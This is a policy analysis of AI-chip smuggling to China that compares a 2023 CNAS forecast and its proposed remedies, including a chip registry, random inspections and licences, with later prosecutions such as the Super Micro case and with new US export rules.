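The headline value of a smuggling case can refer to goods sold, goods exported or goods that reached China. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) adds figures from four US cases to get about $974 million. The total combines $510 million of servers that allegedly reached China in the Super Micro case, $300 million of allegedly smuggled servers in a second case, $160 million of actual and attempted exports in a third, and $3.89 million of wire payments in the fourth.

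The $300 million case concerns EarthMade Computer, a Californian supplier. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced that the company's owner, Greg Lui, was arrested on 1 October 2026 on three counts. Prosecutors allege that Lui and others used false paperwork to send servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, according to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026). One order was for 27 servers, for about $7.6 million. At that price and with eight chips per server, $300 million would buy about 8,500 chips. Epoch AI's April 2026 list does not include the case, which supports Epoch's view that much of the earlier smuggling had yet to surface.

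The $160 million case, against a Texas company called Hao Global, includes a plea deal from which Epoch AI takes a figure of 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. At $35,000 each, they would be worth about $62 million, well under half of the $160 million. In the smallest case, according to Dennis, a Tampa company called Janford Realtor exported 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand before agents stopped a shipment of 50 H200s. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five US cases and reports some guilty pleas and judgments, as well as one ruling that excluded key evidence.

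Singapore's prosecutors have brought fraud charges instead of export charges. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) describes charges against four companies and four people, mostly for allegedly lying to Dell, Super Micro and Asus about who would use the servers. Preliminary investigations traced the servers to Malaysia, and prosecutors can prove this kind of fraud without showing where the servers went next. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that a fifth person faced 41 charges involving 917 servers in November 2026. Epoch AI counts the case as about 15,600 H100s, dividing the $390 million value given by prosecutors by $25,000 a chip.

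Prosecutors in Taiwan have been more specific about destinations. In August 2026 they charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over servers containing B300s, another Blackwell chip. They say 74 servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, and another 56 never left Taiwan, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). By that count, the smugglers delivered 57 percent of the servers they tried to move. The historical cases lacked the total needed to calculate such a rate. But this rate comes from a single scheme that investigators caught, so it is weak evidence of the share delivered by schemes they missed.

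These four cases and the Super Micro case involve roughly 28,000 chips that prosecutors allege or defendants have admitted were delivered to China, about 16,000 of them in the Super Micro case. The delivery of most of these chips remains unproven. The estimate assumes that each server held eight chips and that Epoch AI's average price applies to the Super Micro servers. It is about 6 percent of the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

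### Nvidia's position

Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, long maintained that nobody was smuggling or diverting its most advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Grunewald and Fist record that the company answered earlier reports by insisting that its customers and partners follow all export restrictions, and said that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit".

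On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he did believe "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". This is strong evidence that smuggling happens, since Huang had strong reasons not to say so, but it does not help to choose between 15,000 and 140,000 chips a year.

Huang's testimony about Megaspeed bears more directly on the estimates. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said servers often sit in boxes for weeks or months before a data centre installs them, which could innocently explain part of the gap between Megaspeed's imports and the chips Nvidia catalogued. But he added that Nvidia got the impression Megaspeed did not want it to inspect all the boxes. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed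 denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is investigating. Until the gap is explained, well over a third of Epoch AI's alleged total could be either smuggled or uncounted.

### How the 2023 forecast did

A log-normal distribution fitted to Grunewald and Aird's interval for 2025, 150 to 200,000 chips, implies the following chances.

| Later figure | Year | Chips | Chance the 2023 forecast gave to a higher number |
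|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS main route, using the average from news reports | 2024 | 15,000 | 29% |
| Super Micro servers that allegedly reached China in April and May | 2025 | About 16,000 | 28% |
| Epoch AI, bottom of 90% interval | 2025 | 110,000 | 5% |
| CNAS median | 2024 | 140,000 | 4% |
| Epoch AI median | 2025 | 280,000 | Under 2% |

If the central estimates are right, the forecast was much too low. Epoch AI's median for 2025, the year Grunewald and Aird forecast, is above the top of their interval. The CNAS median is for 2024, and they expected smuggling to grow, so comparing their forecast with that median slightly favors the forecast. If the true number was closer to 15,000, the forecast was reasonable.

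The table counts individual chips because the forecast was also in chips. Epoch AI's median for 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents, but using that figure would make the forecast look worse only because Blackwell chips are more powerful than H100s.

Grunewald and Fist's later version of the forecast, even odds of more than 12,500 chips in 2024, does better. It covers the same year as their new estimate, and even the low figure of 15,000 chips exceeds the threshold. But this is not much of a success, because a forecast of even odds earns the same score whichever way the question turns out. Testing the forecast properly would require knowing how likely they thought 100,000 chips was, and the restated forecast gives only the midpoint.

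The forecast was also conditional on a concerted effort by actors linked to the Chinese state. Grunewald and Fist say that reporting since 2023 shows such an effort under way. Much of that reporting describes commercial brokers, whose trade is legal inside China, according to Epoch AI. An FBI official quoted by the Department of Justice said that Lui allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government, which suggests some official demand. If there was no concerted state-linked effort, the forecast was never strictly tested. Its underlying judgement would still look worse, because ordinary traders would have moved more chips than Grunewald and Aird expected from a concerted campaign.

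The 2023 model was more accurate about the method of smuggling. Its cloud fronts closely resemble what investigators suspect Megaspeed of being, but it got the scale wrong. The typical front in the model bought 8,000 chips a year, while Megaspeed imported 136,000 in less than three years.

### Remote computing and legal sales

None of these estimates includes chips in data centres abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet. Epoch AI leaves them out because US rules generally allowed this remote use when it wrote, with restrictions on certain users and uses. A company that wants to train a model can rent chips in Malaysia instead of smuggling them into China. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony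 Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

The United States has since restricted this option. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the Commerce Department also announced licence requirements for exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. These measures should make chips harder to buy in the usual transit countries, but they may also increase demand for smuggled chips among Chinese companies that can no longer rent them.

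Legal sales probably reduce demand for smuggled chips. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100s, before the United States blocked them in April 2025. The Financial Times then reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips in about three months. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall, according to Epoch AI. But China soon restricted H20 imports itself, and it is unclear whether the black market recovered.

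Legal sales of the H200 could have a larger effect, because the H200 is a much better substitute for the chips that smugglers sell. These sales also make smuggled chips harder to count. An H200 in a Chinese data centre used to be good evidence of smuggling, but researchers now need to know when and from whom the owner bought it.

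## Would the paper's proposed remedies work against the smuggling seen since?

Fist and Grunewald's main proposal in 2023 was a registry of exported AI chips, backed by random inspections. It would probably have exposed the Super Micro scheme, the largest that US prosecutors have alleged since, but only if inspectors had asked for particular chips by serial number. Inspectors who merely visited a warehouse would have been much easier to fool. The US government has since turned mainly to licences, and Congress is debating whether to require a way to verify chips' locations.

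### The four recommendations

The CNAS paper proposes that exporters report every controlled chip they send abroad and that owners report when they resell, lose or destroy one. BIS could collect the data through a licence that it would normally approve. Fist and Grunewald cite as precedent a reporting rule from the 1990s that helps BIS check on certain high-performance computers after shipment. The precedent suggests that BIS could run a registry under familiar rules, but it doesn't show that random inspections would work.

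The second recommendation is a licence or reporting rule for high-volume exports, aimed at the cloud-front route. Exporters might have to visit the buyer, have staff in the United States approve the sale, and forbid resale without a BIS licence. The third is that India, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and six Southeast Asian countries run their own end-user checks, with American training and perhaps trade incentives. The fourth is about $57 million more a year for BIS. Roughly $45 million would modernise enforcement along lines CSIS had proposed, and the rest would pay for the registry and inspections.

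Grunewald and Aird had high confidence only in the registry and the extra money. They thought their other ideas, including licences for key third countries, needed more study.

### Where the 229 inspections come from

Suppose that S controlled chips exist outside the United States and N of them are missing. A chip drawn at random has a chance of 1 − N/S of being where it should be. The chance that n draws all miss the problem is (1 − N/S) multiplied by itself n times. To be confident at level p of finding at least one missing chip, BIS needs that chance to fall to 1 − p:

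(1 − N/S)ⁿ = 1 − p, so n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S).

If 10,000 of 1 million chips are missing, inspectors would need to check about 229 chips at random (ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.99)) to have a 90 percent chance of discovering that at least one is missing. Doing this every six months takes about 460 inspections a year, which Fist and Grunewald round up to 500, or one chip in 2,000.

The answer depends on the share of chips missing, so large-scale smuggling is easy to detect and small-scale smuggling is not.

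| Chips missing | Inspections per half-year, stock of 1 million | Inspections per half-year, stock of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,301 | 23,025 |
| 10,000 | 229 | 2,301 |
| 140,000 (the later CNAS median for 2024) | 15 | 163 |

If smuggling reached anything like the later estimates, even a modest inspection programme should have detected it. But Fist and Grunewald's stated ideal was to hold smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year, and their programme could not confirm that smuggling was that low. With a stock of 10 million chips, checking for 1,000 missing ones would take about 46,000 inspections a year, more than the 30,000 they planned for at full capacity.

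The calculation treats every chip as equally risky. Fist and Grunewald suggest inspecting trusted cloud companies less and doubtful buyers more. The calculation also assumes honest records. BIS cannot select a chip for inspection if nobody registered it, and a smuggler could report a sale to a new shell company and then close the old one. Inspectors also have to recognise when a chip is missing. If they accepted a substitute or an excuse half the time, BIS would need twice as many inspections.

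False alarms are another problem. If 1 percent of the entries were out of date, 229 inspections would find about two chips missing every half-year even if none had been smuggled, and BIS would have to investigate each case.

The formula also does not estimate how many chips smugglers have moved. A sample with no absent chips suggests that fewer than 10,000 are missing. One absent chip among 229 would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with anything from about 100 to 24,000 missing.

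Fist and Grunewald estimate that 500 inspections a year would cost about $10.9 million. Nearly all of that is fixed, including $9.9 million for 33 staff, so 5,000 inspections would cost only $11.8 million. They also estimate $10–12 million for a programme able to inspect 30,000 chips, but at their rate of $200 per inspection, inspecting that many would cost about $16.8 million in total. A pilot that used existing inspectors might cost less than $1 million.

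### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert servers made by Super Micro, a Californian manufacturer: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion of the servers and posed as their end user. Prosecutors allege that $510 million of these servers, about a fifth, reached China, but that figure covers only late April to mid-May 2025. They give no total for the whole scheme, so the share they believe reached China could be anywhere from a fifth to nearly all.

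Super Micro's compliance staff were suspicious and, as the orders grew, held back shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly arranged for a friendly auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space. Prosecutors also say the group filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers, first for a company audit in August 2025 and then for a Commerce Department inspection in December. The Justice Department calls the second episode an attempt and does not say whether the inspectors were fooled.

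Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 and Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says its current leaders did not know about the scheme. The court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*.

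If the allegations are true, the case is evidence against the 2023 proposal on high-volume exports. Super Micro was already auditing the buyer, and approval by staff in the United States would have offered little protection, since one of the accused was a senior executive in California. Fist and Grunewald also suggested that BIS might review each buyer once and then allow unlimited exports. Under that system, a buyer that passed the review with false papers could have kept ordering.

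### A site visit or a posted chip?

Fist and Grunewald call on-site inspection the "gold standard" but prefer a cheaper method. BIS would pick serial numbers from the registry, and the owners would have a short time to mail those chips to a US government office in the region. Staff there would scan each chip to identify it and check for tampering.

This would have been much harder to satisfy with replicas, because a dummy server contains no working chip to send. It would also have worked faster. Inspecting one chip in 2,000 each year would mean about eight requests a year for the roughly 16,000 chips in the $510 million of servers. The chance of at least one request is about 74 percent within two months and 98 percent within six. BIS would probably have asked for a missing chip by mid-July 2025, a month before the company's audit and five months before the government's inspection.

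The scheme's weak point is its assumption that nobody could bring a chip back from China by the deadline without being noticed. This is doubtful for a single chip, since southern China is a few hours by air from most of Southeast Asia and the smugglers know who bought the chip. They would still have to persuade a customer to take apart a working server every six weeks or so. The paper does not set a deadline, and two days would be much harder to meet than two weeks.

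A better site visit could achieve much the same. An inspector who chose servers by serial number, switched them on and read the chips' identities would not accept a replica. Having the inspector choose and test the chips is also the best check on a cloud front, because the front cannot produce chips it has shipped to China.

Random requests would do less against shell companies. Fist and Grunewald suggest exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer. A shell company that bought more might disappear before BIS asked it for a chip. BIS would then learn which distributor had sold the chips but might have nobody to punish.

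### From inspections to location checks

By June 2025 Grunewald and Fist had dropped random inspections from their main proposals. They argued that smugglers could fool manual checks too easily. They cited a broker who had rented space in a Malaysian data centre to hold chips until any Nvidia inspectors had gone.

They proposed a notification rule in place of the full registry. Anyone who moved more than 100 controlled items to a foreign place or owner, or between foreign owners, would have to tell BIS within a month. They thought BIS could run this with its existing budget and powers. The threshold would catch orders like those in the Super Micro case but could miss most of the shell companies in their 2023 model, which typically bought 100 chips a year. The draft also applies to the export category for computers and assemblies that contain the chips. If a server counts as one item, a buyer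 could take 100 eight-chip servers, or 800 chips, without anyone having to report it.

Location verification, the more ambitious idea, has a trusted server send the chip a query and time the reply, which only that chip could have produced. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip look further away, but cannot make it look closer without copying the chip's secret key.

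Chip owners would have to pass this test within a month of shipment and regularly afterwards. The test would work well against the kind of smuggling alleged in the Super Micro case, because replicas cannot respond to it and thousands of chips would have stopped responding at once. But a missing response would not prove smuggling, because servers can sit in boxes for months, as Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate. BIS would still need people to find out why a chip had stopped responding.

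Grunewald and Fist also proposed stricter customer checks by chip companies, more help from intelligence agencies, and whistleblower rewards funded by fines. The rewards look more valuable after the Super Micro indictment, because the alleged scheme needed a buyer's executives, brokers and a shipping company to cooperate, and any of them might have reported it for a reward.

### The Chip Security Act

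Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill would have required location verification within six months. According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. It would give the Commerce Department a year and let it choose among several methods, including "periodic on-site audits".

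Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice because owners can prepare for periodic audits. The Super Micro allegations support this argument. If the Commerce Department chose scheduled audits, it would rely on the kind of check that the defendants allegedly prepared for.

The bill asks only for location checks that are feasible when it becomes law, so their feasibility is a legal question as well as a technical one. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in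 the bill and nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Still, his account could be true, since the association called the requirements only "potentially" infeasible.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip measures for the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

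### Licences for five countries

The executive branch has gone further on licences. BIS gave the risk of diversion as its reason for the new licence requirement covering Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster notes that exporters who use the exception for American-owned buyers must report each transaction. The rule has been in force since 19 November 2026, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise it.

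This is close to the licensing idea that Grunewald and Aird thought needed more study, and stricter than the CNAS version, which covered only high-volume exports. It lets BIS question a buyer before the chips leave, when refusing is still easy. But forged leases and a false end user could also deceive a licensing officer, and a licence does not show where a chip is a year later. The reports required for American buyers are a small step towards a registry.

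Smugglers can also route chips through other countries. Four of the five countries were among the ten that Grunewald and Aird thought were the most likely transit countries. Their list also included Taiwan, India and the Philippines, which are not among the five, and C4ADS has already traced shipments through India.

Third countries have done more through prosecutions than through the verification programmes that Fist and Grunewald proposed. Singapore and Taiwan have brought cases under their own laws. Prosecutions can deter smugglers and reveal their methods, but they usually begin after the chips have gone.

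### Money and staff

In 2025 Grunewald and Fist put the BIS budget at $191 million and urged Congress to grant the White House's request of $313 million for fiscal year 2026. The increase of $122 million is more than twice what they had sought in 2023. At the $300,000 per employee they assumed for the inspection programme, the increase would pay for about 400 people, compared with the roughly 240 who enforced export controls in 2023. The amount BIS received may differ from the request.

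BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly only two in-house Mandarin speakers in May 2024. Even with a chip registry or location system, it would need such staff to follow up each missing chip. Grunewald and Fist argue that spending on enforcement would largely pay for itself, because several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. That is optimistic, as BIS would first have to prove the violations and then collect from companies that may be shells.

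### Costs, allies and the limits of enforcement

Exporters and data centres would bear some of the burden of these measures. Fist and Grunewald reply that data centres already replace failed chips routinely. They estimate that about 5 percent fail each year, or 100 in every 2,000, while their scheme would remove one in 2,000 for inspection. This is a good answer for large operators with spare parts. For smaller operators, Fist and Grunewald propose a government reserve of 100 chips. Big sellers mostly already have the data that the notification rule would require.

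The burden on friendly countries is harder to dismiss. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warns that the new licences could raise the cost of data centres in Thailand and favour American cloud companies, which can use the exception. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports that Singapore's government responded by defending the country as a "trusted international business hub". Such complaints can change policy, as in May 2025, when BIS abandoned a much broader worldwide licensing system after protests from industry and allies. Location verification could ease the burden if BIS offered faster licences to buyers whose chips regularly passed location checks.

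A more basic objection is that enforcement cannot make the controls succeed. This is partly supported by Grunewald and Fist's estimate that smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the computing power for training AI that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 percent. At the median, stopping all smuggling would have left China with about 90 percent of what it obtained that year. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, at least until the November 2026 rule.

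Fist and Grunewald replied in 2023 that enforcement is worthwhile even if it only makes smuggling slower and more expensive. They also expected smuggled chips to matter more in 2025, after the United States blocked the H20. Both points are reasonable, but they support a more modest aim than the tens or hundreds of chips a year they first hoped for. Cutting smuggling from 140,000 chips to 500 would mean stopping more than 99 percent of it.
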